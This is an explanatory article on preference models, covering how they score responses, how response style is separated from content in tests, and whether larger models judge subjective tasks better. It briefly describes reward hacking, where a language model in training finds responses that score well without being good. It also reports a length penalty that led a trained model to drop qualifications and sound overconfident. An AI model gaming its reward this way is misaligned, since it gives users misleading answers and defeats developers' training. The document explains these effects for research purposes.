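# Do larger preference models judge subjective tasks better once response style is controlled?

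## Preference models, subjective tasks and what scale means

A preference model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Of two responses to the same prompt, the one that people would prefer should score higher. Many papers call it a "reward model" because developers use the score as the reward when they train a language model by reinforcement learning. The language model generates responses, the preference model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the language model towards responses that score well. A fault in the preference model can therefore end up in the language model.

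Some tasks do not need a preference model, because a program can compare a maths answer with the known solution or run code against tests. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) contrasts these rule-based checks, which require a correct answer, with reward models that learn from human preference data. A cover letter or a short story has no correct answer, so a learned preference score is often the only training signal. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026), which documents a vision-language model, assigns open-ended generation to "learned preference models and heuristic constraints". *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a study from Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University, calls the preference model's role in subjective areas "indispensable".

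Rubric-based rewards are now an alternative to preference models for subjective tasks. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes how they work. A rubric splits quality into explicit criteria, a language model marks the response on each, and the combined marks become the reward. A model is still judging work that has no answer key, and the training depends heavily on how well it judges.

Larger preference models are clearly better at spotting errors, but on subjective tasks the gain from size has looked small or absent. One possible reason is style, which includes surface features such as a response's length and its use of lists, headers and bold text. If the test labels favour long, heavily formatted answers and larger models give those features less weight, the test will understate how well larger models judge. Researchers therefore apply style control, which stops differences in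 style from deciding how a preference model ranks against others.

### From language model to score

A language model's final layer turns the hidden state, the model's internal representation of the text so far, into probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word). To build a scalar preference model, developers replace that layer with a linear layer, which takes a weighted sum of the hidden state at the last token to produce a single number. The rest of the network starts with what it learned from ordinary text. Developers then train the whole model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one response in each pair labelled as preferred.

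A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, for ranking items from paired comparisons, connects scores to labels. Write r(A) and r(B) for the two scores. Then

P(A preferred) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The sigmoid converts the gap between two scores into a probability between 0 and 1, so equal scores give a probability of one half and a wide gap gives near-certainty. Because only the gap matters, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *HelpSteer2*, a dataset paper from NVIDIA, that adding the same amount to the scores of all responses to a given prompt changes no predictions, so scores are meaningful only within one prompt. For example, a poem that scores 2 for one prompt is not necessarily better than an email that scores 1 for another.

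Training lowers the average of −log P(labelled choice), using the natural logarithm. The test loss is the same average on pairs the model has not seen, and lower is better. A model that always gives both responses the same score has a test loss of 0.69.

The documentation for Qwen's *WorldPM-72B*, a scalar preference model with 72 billion parameters, includes scores for two responses to a request for tips for better sleep. One response offers three numbered tips (a regular schedule, no screens for an hour before bed, a cool dark room) and scores 0.63. The other suggests going to bed earlier, taking pills or watching television until tired, and scores −1.64. The gap of 2.27 means the model gives the numbered answer a 0.91 probability of being preferred. If the rater also preferred that answer, the test loss for this pair is about 0.10. If the rater preferred the other one, the loss is about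 2.37. The better advice is also longer and formatted as a list, so this pair alone doesn't show whether the model scored the advice or the formatting.

A generative preference model keeps the original last layer and writes its verdict as text. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure, which is to give a language model the criteria and ask it to judge the responses by them. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) distinguishes answer-only judges, which output just the letter A or B, from thinking judges, which write out their reasoning first.

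The two designs have different weaknesses. A scalar model scores each response separately, so its scores always form one consistent ranking, even when people's preferences don't. A generative judge that sees both responses together can change its verdict when their order changes, which is why Raychev and colleagues ran their judges on both orders during training. Aggarwal and colleagues argue that scalar models are prone to reward hacking because they produce no reasoning. In reward hacking, a language model in training finds responses that score well without being good. There is evidence about size for both designs, but a result for one may not carry over to the other.

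### Accuracy and test loss

Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the response labelled as better gets the higher score. Test loss also depends on the size of the gap between the scores, so one can improve without the other.

If a model agrees with the labels on seven of ten pairs, and its two scores differ by 1 in every pair, its accuracy is 70% and its test loss is 0.61. Multiplying every score by three doesn't change the order of any pair, so accuracy stays at 70%. But the loss rises to 0.95, because the loss on each of the three misranked pairs goes from 1.31 to 3.05. The model now has a higher loss than one that always gives both responses the same score.

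Neural networks drift this way in practice. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reports classifiers whose accuracy improved while the quality of their probabilities fell. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) note in *Iterative Data Smoothing* that a preference model's test loss can worsen after a single pass through the training data, and they explain this with a toy case. Option 1 is truly better than option 3, and a rater would choose it 73% of the time, but the data contain only one comparison between them. The scores that minimise the training loss then put an infinite gap between the two options, and with probability 0.27 that gap favours the wrong one.

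It is less certain how much this matters for current preference models. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) examines models from the RewardBench 2 leaderboard and finds that those whose probabilities match observed frequencies also tend to be accurate, though the correlation is imperfect. Loss on a subjective test set can therefore rise because the model gets more pairs wrong or because it gets the same pairs wrong by a wider margin. The distinction matters because the WorldPM study reports its main size comparisons in test loss.

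### Adversarial, objective and subjective test sets

Wang and colleagues sort the test sets in the WorldPM study into three kinds, and the sorting is useful well beyond their paper.

An adversarial test set deliberately makes the worse response look good. The chat portion of RM-Bench, a benchmark for preference models, creates the worse response by inserting a factual error into another response, so a model that judges responses by their polish will miss the error.

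An objective test set pairs a response that is verifiably correct with one that is not. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) took problems from existing benchmarks, such as the mathematics benchmark MATH, and sampled 32 answers to each from a single language model. They checked the answers automatically and drew pairs with one right and one wrong answer. Style is a poor guide to correctness on these pairs. A baseline that judges by verbosity alone averaged 46%, slightly worse than guessing.

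In a subjective test set, each label records someone's overall preference rather than a correct answer. For example, if a user asks a chatbot for a birthday message, reads two versions and votes for the second, that vote is the label. Three such test sets recur in research on preference model size, and they differ mainly in who labelled them.

Frick and colleagues built PPE-Human from 16,038 votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where a visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks one. The votes come from 6,120 people and cover 20 language models and prompts in more than 121 languages. Frick and colleagues exclude ties when computing accuracy. The voters received no training or criteria, and each pair has a single vote from the person who wrote the prompt, so the data are close to ordinary use but noisy.

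HelpSteer2 is much more controlled. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA used about 1,000 annotators in the United States, who followed written guidelines and rated each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other attributes. The final dataset has 10,681 prompts with two responses each, and at least three people rated every response. Comparing the two helpfulness ratings turns a prompt into a preference pair. Annotator agreement on helpfulness was 0.47 in the first round and 0.79 in the finished dataset, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

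That rise came partly from clearer instructions and partly from discarding data. The final set excludes about half of all annotations, and the team dropped prompts where annotators' helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points. They acknowledge that such gaps can reflect real differences in preference as well as mistakes, so HelpSteer2 probably under-represents prompts on which people's tastes differ.

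RMB-Helpful, the helpfulness part of the RMB benchmark, uses labels from GPT-4 Turbo. For each prompt, the model listed five features of a good response, then scored every response on a five-point scale according to those features. Zhou and colleagues paired responses with different scores and left out the easiest pairs, those with a score gap of 2.5 or more. When they asked people to judge a sample of 200 pairs, the human choice matched GPT-4's on 75.4% of the helpfulness pairs. A preference model could therefore reproduce GPT-4's labels perfectly and still differ from human raters on about a quarter of pairs, so a score on RMB-Helpful mainly measures agreement with GPT-4.

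None of the three measures taste alone. In HelpSteer2, ratings of helpfulness correlate at 0.94 with ratings of factual correctness but only 0.06 with ratings of verbosity. PPE-Human includes 2,564 mathematics prompts. "Subjective" describes how the labels were produced, and many of the pairs still contain an error that a knowledgeable judge would catch. A model might therefore improve on a subjective test set by knowing more facts, without getting better at judging what people like.

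### Two meanings of scale

"Scaling" a preference model can mean increasing either its model size, which is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), or its training-set size, which is the number of pairs it learns from. One model can be larger than another by the first measure and smaller by the second. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 team trained a preference model with 340 billion parameters on about ten thousand pairs, while the smallest model in the WorldPM study has 1.5 billion parameters and trained on data at the scale of 15 million pairs from the question-and-answer forum StackExchange.

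A fair test of model size keeps the training pairs and the family of base models fixed, which leaderboards seldom do. On the objective pairs of Frick and colleagues, Athene-RM-70B averaged 69% and Athene-RM-8B, from the same family, averaged 62%. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, from a different developer, averaged 61%. Comparing only Nemotron with the 8B model would suggest that size makes no difference, but that comparison mixes size with data and training method.

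When researchers claim that a preference model "scales", they usually mean that its loss follows a power law:

loss = β × X^(−α).

Here X is the model size, the training-set size or the computation spent on training, β sets the overall level of the loss, and α, the scaling exponent, sets how fast the loss falls as X grows. If α were 0.05, for example, every doubling of X would lower the loss by about 3.4%, and a tenfold increase would lower it by about 11%. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the points lie on a straight line, so researchers can use small, cheap models to forecast the loss of large ones.

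Such lines do occur in preference modelling. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) fitted one to validation loss against computation, and the fit accounted for 99% of the variation. The loss was measured on the project's own validation data, so the fit doesn't show how the same models would do on votes about birthday messages. Noisy labels also limit how far any such line can fall. If raters split 70 to 30 on every pair in a test set, even a model that predicts the exact split has a test loss of 0.61, and adding parameters can't lower it.

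Researchers have three main explanations for the weak or missing trend on subjective test sets. The first is that larger preference models do judge subjective tasks better, but labels that reward long, heavily formatted answers have hidden the improvement. The second is that larger models have more knowledge and are better at finding errors, so size stops helping when the choice between two sound responses is only a matter of taste. The third is that people disagree so often that models of every size reach a label ceiling, the highest accuracy that any single-score model can reach on the test set.

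## How response style is separated from content in a test

Style can hide an improvement in larger preference models only if it substantially affects the labels. Two studies from 2026 measured this effect in large collections of human judgements.

### How much style moves votes

The French government runs a public arena called Compar:IA, which works much like Chatbot Arena. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,113 French-language votes on 116 models, leaving out ties. They reconstructed the text each visitor could see when voting and counted the formatting elements in it. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model that predicts the winner from which models wrote the answers and how their formatting differed.

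An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19.0% higher odds of winning, which raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 54% when the answers are otherwise evenly matched. Headers raised the odds by 9.1%, lists by 6.6% and emoji by 3.5%, while code blocks made no detectable difference. These features tend to appear together, so how much each one contributes is uncertain. For example, headers raised the odds by 22.3% when the statistical model included no other formatting. Formatting also overlaps with length. On the votes with complete measurements, the increase for bold text fell from 20.4% to 11.0% once the model also included length, readability and vocabulary.

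A few percentage points per vote can still change a leaderboard. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted for formatting, the ratings of 87 of the 116 models changed by a statistically significant amount. Mistral-large-2512, which formats heavily, fell from 3rd to 24th place, and GPT-5.3 rose from 45th to 27th. The overall order stayed mostly the same, with a correlation of 0.985 between the ratings before and after.

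Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, found that length mattered more in PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Its participants typed a prompt, saw answers from up to four language models and rated each answer from 1 to 100. The reanalysis covers 29,347 answers and 1,396 people. Among answers to the same prompt, those one standard deviation longer were rated 5.56 points higher, after controlling for which model wrote the answer and its position on the screen. Relevance to the prompt, measured automatically, was associated with 3.69 more points, and lists and headings with 1.93 more.

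In later turns of the PRISM conversations, where participants rated two answers from the same model, the length effect was 1.84 points. The best and worst answers in a conversation typically differed by 52 points, so length was one of many influences. Neither study shows that style caused the preferences, because a longer answer may also contain more useful material.

### The style-control regression

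The method in Wang and colleagues' WorldPM study began as a length correction for AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark for language models. Researchers at Chatbot Arena then extended it to formatting. They use it to rank the language models that write answers, whereas Wang and colleagues use it to compare the preference models that judge those answers.

The method starts by measuring four features of each response: its length in tokens, and its numbers of lists, headers and bold elements. For each feature, the style difference between responses A and B is

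Z = (Z(A) − Z(B)) / (Z(A) + Z(B)).

This is a relative difference, so 600 tokens against 200 gives the same value as 60 against 20. The result always lies between −1 and 1. Even one bold phrase against none gives the maximum value of 1, the same as twenty against none. Wang and colleagues then normalise the differences, which puts the four features on a common scale.

The preference model supplies the other ingredient, the gap between its two scores, D = r(A) − r(B). A weighted sum combines them:

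R = αD + βZ.

α is the weight on the preference model's judgement, and β contains a separate weight for each of the four style features. These symbols are unrelated to the α and β of a scaling law. The sigmoid of R is the predicted probability that the rater chose A. Fitting finds the α and β with the lowest average loss on the labelled pairs. D comes from the preference model under test, so each model gets its own weights.

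Suppose response A has 600 tokens, response B has 200, and they have the same formatting. The preference model slightly favours the shorter one, with D = −0.2. The style difference is 400/800 = 0.5 before normalising, a step this example skips. If the fit gives α = 1 and β = 0.8, then

R = 1 × (−0.2) + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2.

The predicted chance that the rater chose the longer answer rises from 0.45 to 0.55. The loss on this pair falls from 0.80 to 0.60 if the rater chose the longer answer, and rises from 0.60 to 0.80 if the rater chose the shorter one. The fitted β is positive only if raters choose the longer answer often enough for the decreases in loss to outweigh the increases.

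The labels stay the same and are still biased towards long answers. The regression supplies every preference model with the raters' average style preference, so no model can gain an advantage by having learned it.

Suppose raters choose the longer answer 55% of the time on pairs like this one. One preference model ignores style and gives D = −0.2. Another judges the content identically but has also learned the raters' preference for length, so it gives D = 0.2. Without style control, their expected losses are 0.71 and 0.69, so the style-neutral model looks worse. With style control, the fit adds 0.4 to the neutral model's gap and nothing to the other's, and both have a loss of 0.69. A model that overrates length, with D = 0.6, would get a negative β that brings its gap down to 0.2 as well. The correction helps a model more the further its use of style is from the raters', so on a test whose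 labels favour long answers, a style-neutral model gains more than one that already matches the raters' preference.

The weight α can lower the test loss by itself, by correcting overconfidence. In the earlier example, tripling a model's scores raised its test loss to 0.95, and an α of about 0.28 would bring it back down to 0.61. When Wang and colleagues report results without style control, they set β to zero but still fit α, so the difference between their results with and without style control is due to style alone. Both sets of results are lower than the raw test loss, so part of the drop from the raw loss to the style-controlled loss comes from fitting α.

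### Other ways to control for style

AlpacaEval has GPT-4 Turbo compare a language model's answers with a set of reference answers. Its length-controlled version fits a regression to the judge's choices, with the difference in length as one term. It then sets that term to zero to estimate the win rate if the two answers were equally long. The WorldPM method keeps its style term because it scores predictions against labels that still reflect a preference for style.

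Correcting win rates for answer length can change which version of a preference model appears to train the better writer. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, trained the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct on labels from the preference model GRM. The trained model had a raw AlpacaEval win rate of 47.5% and a length-controlled rate of 37.5%. They then repeated the training after subtracting a length penalty from GRM's scores. The new model's answers were 28% shorter, its raw win rate fell to 40.2%, and its length-controlled rate rose to 44.5%.

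AlpacaEval grades language models, so it tests a preference model only indirectly, through the answers that the preference model helps to produce. RM-Bench tests preference models directly, using a correct and an incorrect answer to the same prompt, each written in several styles that range from concise to detailed with markdown formatting. The correct answer has the richer style in Easy comparisons, the same style as the incorrect answer in Normal ones, and the plainer style in Hard ones. A preference model that ignored style would do about equally well on all three.

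Shinoda and colleagues tested a preference model called FsfairX, first as released and then with two corrections to its scores. One correction subtracts a fixed penalty per character. The other estimates how scores vary with length and subtracts that effect.

| FsfairX accuracy on RM-Bench (%) | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 | 71.3 |
| With a fixed length penalty | 82.4 | 77.1 | 59.6 | 73.0 |
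| With the estimated length effect removed | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 | 71.3 |

As released, FsfairX does no better than guessing when the incorrect answer has the richer style. Removing the estimated length effect overcorrects, and the model then does badly when the correct answer has the richer style. Overall accuracy is the same before and after, so the switch from favoring richer style to penalizing it is visible only when accuracy is split by which answer has the richer style.

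RM-Bench needs an answer key but not a statistical model of how style affects people, because an incorrect solution remains incorrect after someone reformats it. On a subjective task, such as choosing between two birthday messages, a vote applies only to the exact texts the voter saw. If a researcher cuts one message in half, nobody knows whether the voter would still have preferred it, so restyling a subjective test set would mean collecting the votes again.

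Some benchmarks, such as WritingPreferenceBench for creative writing, keep only pairs whose responses are about equally long, so length can't decide the label. This makes the test set smaller and less typical. The responses can still differ in formatting and tone, and matching on each additional feature removes more pairs.

### Assumptions behind the regression

The regression's main advantage is that it works on votes people have already cast, but it assumes that each style feature has a linear effect of the same strength on every prompt.

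The Compar:IA votes give some support for adding up the separate effects of formatting features. Zilinskas and colleagues tested all ten pairs of their features, such as bold text with headers, and found no pair with a reliable effect beyond the sum of the two separate effects.

The evidence for a linear effect of length is weaker. One standard deviation more length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning among shorter Compar:IA answers, but only 6.3% higher odds among longer ones. The relative formula for Z partly accounts for this difference, because an extra 100 tokens gives a Z of 0.33 against a 100-token answer and 0.05 against a 1,000-token answer.

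A dataset of legal work suggests that the size of the length gap may hardly matter. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers compared AI-written documents of different intended quality, and the better document was almost always longer. The lawyers picked the better document 64.0% of the time when the length gap was smallest (337 words or less) and 65.7% of the time when it was largest (962 words or more). They may have responded to which document was longer and paid little attention to how much longer it was. If voters behave the same way, a linear term corrects too little for length when the gap is small and too much when it is large.

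The effect of style also changes with the prompt. On Compar:IA, bold text was associated with 63.7% higher odds of winning in conversations about politics and 15.0% higher odds in those about education, though the estimates for smaller topics are imprecise. Code blocks helped in coding tasks and hurt in writing tasks. Bold text was associated with 30.1% higher odds when the visitor voted after one exchange, and 7.4% higher odds after longer conversations. In the PRISM data, Chen and colleagues found that length affected ratings more when the prompt was long or the topic controversial, and less when the person had asked for shorter answers in other conversations.

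A single β per feature averages over these differences. A preference model that has learned to reward bold text in advice but not in translations therefore keeps some of its advantage after style control, because the regression adjusts only for the average effect of bold text.

An average correction can also look complete when it isn't. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) applied the length correction that overshot on FsfairX to five preference models. Across all AlpacaEval responses pooled, it cut the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. Among responses to the same prompt, however, four of the five models now gave lower scores to longer answers, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction. That experiment changed the preference models' scores, whereas style control changes only the evaluation,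 but both rely on one pooled estimate of length's effect.

The weights are also fitted to the same labels used to score the model, which risks overfitting. Wang and colleagues define the fit as a minimum over the evaluation pairs and describe no separate set for estimating the weights. Overfitting is unlikely to be serious with one α and four values of β. By a standard approximation, fitting k numbers to n pairs makes the average loss look about k/n better than it would be on new pairs. With five numbers, that is 0.0005 for 10,000 pairs and 0.01 for 500 pairs. The larger figure could matter when two models are close.

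A controlled result shows how well a preference model could predict the labels when combined with weights tuned to those labels. Developers normally use the raw score, without those weights, when they use the preference model to train a language model.

The four features also leave out many aspects of style. Vocabulary variety, measured as the share of different words within a moving 50-word window, had the strongest association with winning in the full Compar:IA analysis, apart from one measure that length distorts. One standard deviation more variety went with 16.8% higher odds of winning, compared with 11.0% for bold text and 8.3% for length. Variety was almost unrelated to length, so controlling for length would not remove its association with winning.

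Tone is also missing. Shinoda and colleagues counted exclamation marks, as in an answer that opens with "Sure!". On RewardBench, another benchmark for preference models, FsfairX chose the better response in 90.8% of pairs when that response had more exclamation marks and in 71.1% when it had fewer.

Style-controlled rankings depend on which features are adjusted for. On the Compar:IA votes with complete measurements, ratings adjusted for formatting alone correlated at 0.967 with the raw ratings. Also adjusting for length and language lowered the correlation to 0.931, and 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places.

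### When length carries content

One objection to all of these methods is that they remove some real quality along with style. A legal memo, for example, may be longer because it covers an extra exception. In the PRISM data, participants judged longer answers to be more factual and informative, and they may often have been right.

Yang and colleagues tested how much preferences depend on length by reversing which document was longer. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote an excellent, a good and an intermediate version of a document for each of 30 legal tasks. The excellent versions were typically about twice as long as the intermediate ones.

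To reverse the length gap, the researchers kept the excellent document and had the model write a new version of the weaker one that was longer by the same number of words. If the excellent document had 1,000 words and the weaker one 600, the new target was 1,400. Twelve lawyers from the original study then made 300 comparisons that matched pairs they had judged before.

The lawyers chose the excellent document 70.3% of the time before the reversal and 43.7% after it, so they now preferred the supposedly weaker document. Yang and colleagues split the original advantage with a simple model, in which the excellent document's win rate is 50 plus a quality component and a length component, and the reversal flips the sign of the length component. The length component is therefore half of the 26.7-point drop, or about 13.3 points, which leaves 7.0 points of the original 20.3-point advantage for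 everything else. On this estimate, about 66% of the advantage is associated with length, although any share from roughly 43% to 94% fits the data.

Yang and colleagues don't call that 66% a bias. A model that has to write 1,400 words instead of 600 may add useful analysis, so the longer documents may also have been better. The experiment shows that length and whatever comes with it had a large effect on expert judgement, but it doesn't show how much of that effect was a mistake.

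The style-control regression has the same limitation. Suppose one preference model detects that the longer of two memos covers an additional exception, and a second model does not. If the raters valued the exception, the β term still credits the second model for the longer memo, which narrows the gap between the models. Style control can therefore hide a real difference in judgement as well as reveal one. Its results are easiest to interpret when length adds little substance, and harder to interpret for prompts that call for thorough answers.

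Zilinskas and colleagues checked whether their adjustment removed bias or quality by comparing the rankings with seven capability benchmarks that don't involve votes. If formatting were only a distraction, adjusting for it should improve agreement with these benchmarks, but it slightly lowered agreement on all seven. For the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and covered 38 of the models, the correlation fell from 0.717 to 0.703. None of the seven differences was statistically clear, so the comparison doesn't favour either ranking. Mathematics and programming benchmarks are also a poor guide to how well a model does subjective tasks such as writing a cover letter.

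On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, turning on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium 2508 from 2nd to 28th. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side. To separate bias from quality, they propose an experiment that randomly varies an answer's formatting while keeping its content fixed.

### When one bias replaces another

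Style control changes how a test scores a preference model without changing the model. Developers who want a less biased model often penalise length during training. Lamparth and colleagues show that this can shift the bias to a different feature, which they call reward bias substitution.

In one experiment, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, was trained by reinforcement learning against a preference model, with a penalty subtracted for every token. With the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Confidence and accuracy did not change when the model was trained without the penalty, so the penalty caused both shifts. A likely reason is that hedging takes words, so a model penalized for length drops its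 qualifications. Preference models also tend to give higher scores to answers that sound sure.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that scores on a fixed set of responses can't rule this out. They construct four cases that have the same preference model, correction and fixed-test results, and differ only in the language model at the start of training. In one case the correction works cleanly, and in another it works but strengthens a second bias. In the other two the language model gets worse, and in one of these there is also a shift to another bias. The proof applies to every score that depends only on the fixed responses, including RM-Bench's accuracy split by style. It shows that such failures are possible but not how common they are.

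The same limitation affects comparisons between preference models of different sizes. If a larger model gives less weight to length and formatting and does well on a style-controlled test, it might be judging content better, or it might be relying on something the four features don't measure, such as a confident tone. Lamparth and colleagues recommend checking what a preference model selects in practice, either by keeping its top-scoring answer from a batch of samples or by training a language model against it. They advise doing this with at least two different language models and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

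## The view that larger models do improve and style hid it

The strongest evidence for this view comes from the WorldPM study, in which Wang and colleagues trained preference models of three sizes on the same forum votes and compared them with and without style control. On this view, larger models gain accuracy by judging content better but lose some by giving less weight to length, which the labels reward.

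The two effects can cancel out, as in this invented example. Suppose that 70 of 100 voters chose the response with better content and the other 30 simply chose the longer one. A small model gets 70% of the content votes right and picks the longer response in 70% of the length votes, so it agrees with 49 + 21 = 70 voters. A large model gets 76% of the content votes right but picks the longer response in only 56% of the length votes, so it also agrees with about 53 + 17 = 70 voters, even though it judges content better.

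### Training on forum votes

StackExchange is a network of more than 170 question-and-answer boards, with most of its content on programming and mathematics. Readers vote replies up or down, and the asker can accept a reply. Wang and colleagues scored each reply by its upvotes minus its downvotes, counting acceptance as one more upvote. They sampled pairs of differently scored replies to the same question and labelled the higher-scoring reply in each pair as preferred.

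In one of these pairs, from a board on freelancing, a beginner wants paid work building the visible part of websites without learning the server side. The preferred reply, with 11 votes, explains at length why some knowledge of server code is hard to avoid. The other, with 8 votes, recommends building a portfolio by making sample pages for friends and volunteer groups. Both replies are reasonable, and the vote was close.

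Narrow margins like this one were as useful for training as wide ones. Models trained on pairs with a gap of one or two votes agreed with 63.1% of the Chatbot Arena votes in PPE-Human, compared with 62.5% for those trained on gaps of 11 or more.

Wang and colleagues chose StackExchange after a trial with 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on StackExchange agreed with 62.8% of the PPE-Human votes, compared with 60.2% for Quora and 55.1% for Reddit. Training on the mathematics board alone gave 62.9%, so the model could learn something about Arena voters' preferences from mathematics posts.

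They also tried to clean the labels by removing pairs on which an existing 72B preference model disagreed with the forum voters. For StackExchange, this raised agreement on PPE-Human only from 62.8% to 63.5%. They decided against filtering because it would push the new model towards the old model's criteria. The labels in the main experiment therefore come from forum users, uncorrected by any language model.

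In the main experiment, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters for one pass through about 15 million pairs, or roughly 30 billion tokens, in batches of about 10,000 pairs. All three models used the same learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the model, so they differ only in size. However, the researchers checked learning rate and batch size only on the 7B model, so the chosen settings may suit the other two less well.

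They used three adversarial, six objective and three subjective test sets, none drawn from StackExchange. They removed some pairs from MBPP-Plus, an objective programming test, because of a style bias in Claude 3 Haiku's answers. Correctness and length had a correlation of about −0.6 in those answers, so a preference model could have scored well just by choosing the shorter program.

### The size comparison before and after style control

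On the adversarial test sets, the test loss of all three models fell along a power law as they trained on more pairs. The 1.5B model did not improve on any of the six objective sets. The 7B model improved slightly on MBPP-Plus and on IFEval, which tests whether a response follows instructions, but it got worse on harder tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The 72B model improved on all six.

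On the subjective test sets without style control, the 1.5B model's results differed from those of the 7B and 72B models, but those two didn't differ notably from each other. More training pairs didn't lower the loss of any of the three. A tenfold increase in parameters had turned worsening results on GPQA into improving ones, but it seemed to make no difference to predicting votes on Chatbot Arena.

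Wang and colleagues then applied the style-control regression, with these results:

| Subjective test set | Source of the labels | Effect of style control on test loss | 72B compared with 7B after control |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE-Human | Chatbot Arena visitors | Substantial | Better |
| HelpSteer2 | Trained annotators | Minimal | Better |
| RMB-Helpful | GPT-4 | Substantial | Slightly worse |

The drop in loss from style control also grew with model size and with the number of training pairs. The regression helps a model more when its use of style differs more from the raters', which suggests that the larger models' use of style had moved away from that of Arena voters and GPT-4. Most of the effect came from length. Controlling for length alone changed the results more than controlling for formatting alone, and controlling for both worked best.

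Style control also shifted the results on some objective and adversarial sets, including MBPP-Plus and GPQA, but there the gap between controlled and uncontrolled results stayed constant or narrowed as training went on. If the regression simply suited models with more training, the gap should have widened on those sets too. The widening on subjective sets is therefore probably related to their labels.

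The HelpSteer2 results fit this view in one respect. The dataset's helpfulness ratings barely correlate with verbosity, so the regression had little style preference to add, and style control had little effect.

But the same result narrows the claim that style *hid* an improvement. If style control barely changes the HelpSteer2 losses, any lead the 72B model has on that set was already visible without it. On the GPT-4 labels, style control did not put the 72B model ahead. PPE-Human is the only one of the three test sets where style control changed the results substantially and the larger model was ahead afterward.

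PPE-Human is still important because it is the test set where a casual preference for long answers seems most likely. It is also the closest of the three to what developers usually want to predict, which is whether a chatbot user will like the answer.

### Why larger models might rely less on length

Wang and colleagues propose that preference models first rely on length and formatting, which are easy to detect, and later learn to judge content, and that larger models get further in this process. To test this, they measured how closely each model's choices tracked response length on held-out StackExchange pairs.

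Their measure is the phi coefficient, which is the correlation between two variables that each have two possible values. Here the variables are which response is longer and which gets the higher score. If the longer response is equally likely to come first or second in a pair, phi is the share of pairs in which the model picks the longer response minus the share in which it picks the shorter one. A model that picks the longer response 60% of the time then has a phi of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. A phi of zero means that length does not help predict which response the model will pick.

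Phi for both length and amount of formatting tended to fall as the models got larger and trained on more pairs. The forum users' votes also correlated with length, but less strongly than the models' choices did. The models therefore exaggerated a preference in their training data, and the larger models exaggerated it less.

Splitting the held-out pairs by length shows where the improvement came from. The longer reply got more votes in the freelancing pair, but the shorter one did in a pair from the physics board, where someone asked whether a planet that doesn't rotate could have gravity. A short reply explaining that everything with mass has gravity got 4 votes, while a much longer one that digressed into tidal locking, Pluto's moon and a book by Isaac Asimov got none.

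Very early in training, accuracy was already 82% on pairs where voters had preferred the longer reply, but only 57% where they had preferred the shorter one. Accuracy on the first group stayed roughly stable for the rest of training. On the second group, it rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the number of training pairs doubled.

These figures are closely connected to the fall in phi. Wang and colleagues don't give the share of held-out pairs in which forum voters preferred the longer reply, but suppose it was 60%. At the start, the model picks the longer reply in 82% of those pairs and 43% of the rest, or 66.4% of all pairs, which gives a phi of 0.33. The voters' phi is 0.20. If the model's accuracy on the shorter-preferred pairs rises from 57% to 70% and nothing else changes, it picks the longer reply in 61.2% of all pairs and its phi falls to 0.22. Its overall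 accuracy rises from 72% to 77%.

So the model improved on one group of pairs without losing correct predictions on the other. It learned to recognise when a longer reply was worse, which is stronger evidence of better judgement than a general shift towards short replies would be.

The calculation also shows that a model that predicted every forum vote correctly would have the same phi as the forum voters, which is above zero. Wang and colleagues describe the larger models as more "style-neutral", but on these pairs the models' preference for length was moving towards that of StackExchange users. That would lower their accuracy on PPE-Human only if Arena voters reward length more than the models do. The phi analysis can't show whether Arena voters do, because it covers only StackExchange pairs.

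Other results suggest that the change does carry over to new material. HelpSteer2 includes verbosity ratings, so Wang and colleagues could also test the models on pairs where the wordier response counts as preferred. The loss on these pairs rose with training, as expected if the models were giving less weight to length. When the models picked the best answer from large batches of samples, the 72B model chose shorter answers than the 7B model did.

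The regression's fitted weights would be more direct evidence. A positive weight on length that grew with model size would show that larger models needed a stronger preference for length added to match Arena voters. The paper doesn't report these weights, so readers have to infer the direction of the correction from the other results.

### Evidence from other preference models

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) also found that preference models reward style more than people do. The researchers had a language model rewrite responses to exaggerate one feature at a time (length, list structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness) while keeping the rest as similar as possible. For example, the model expanded a ten-word sentence on the benefits of exercise to about forty words that made much the same points.

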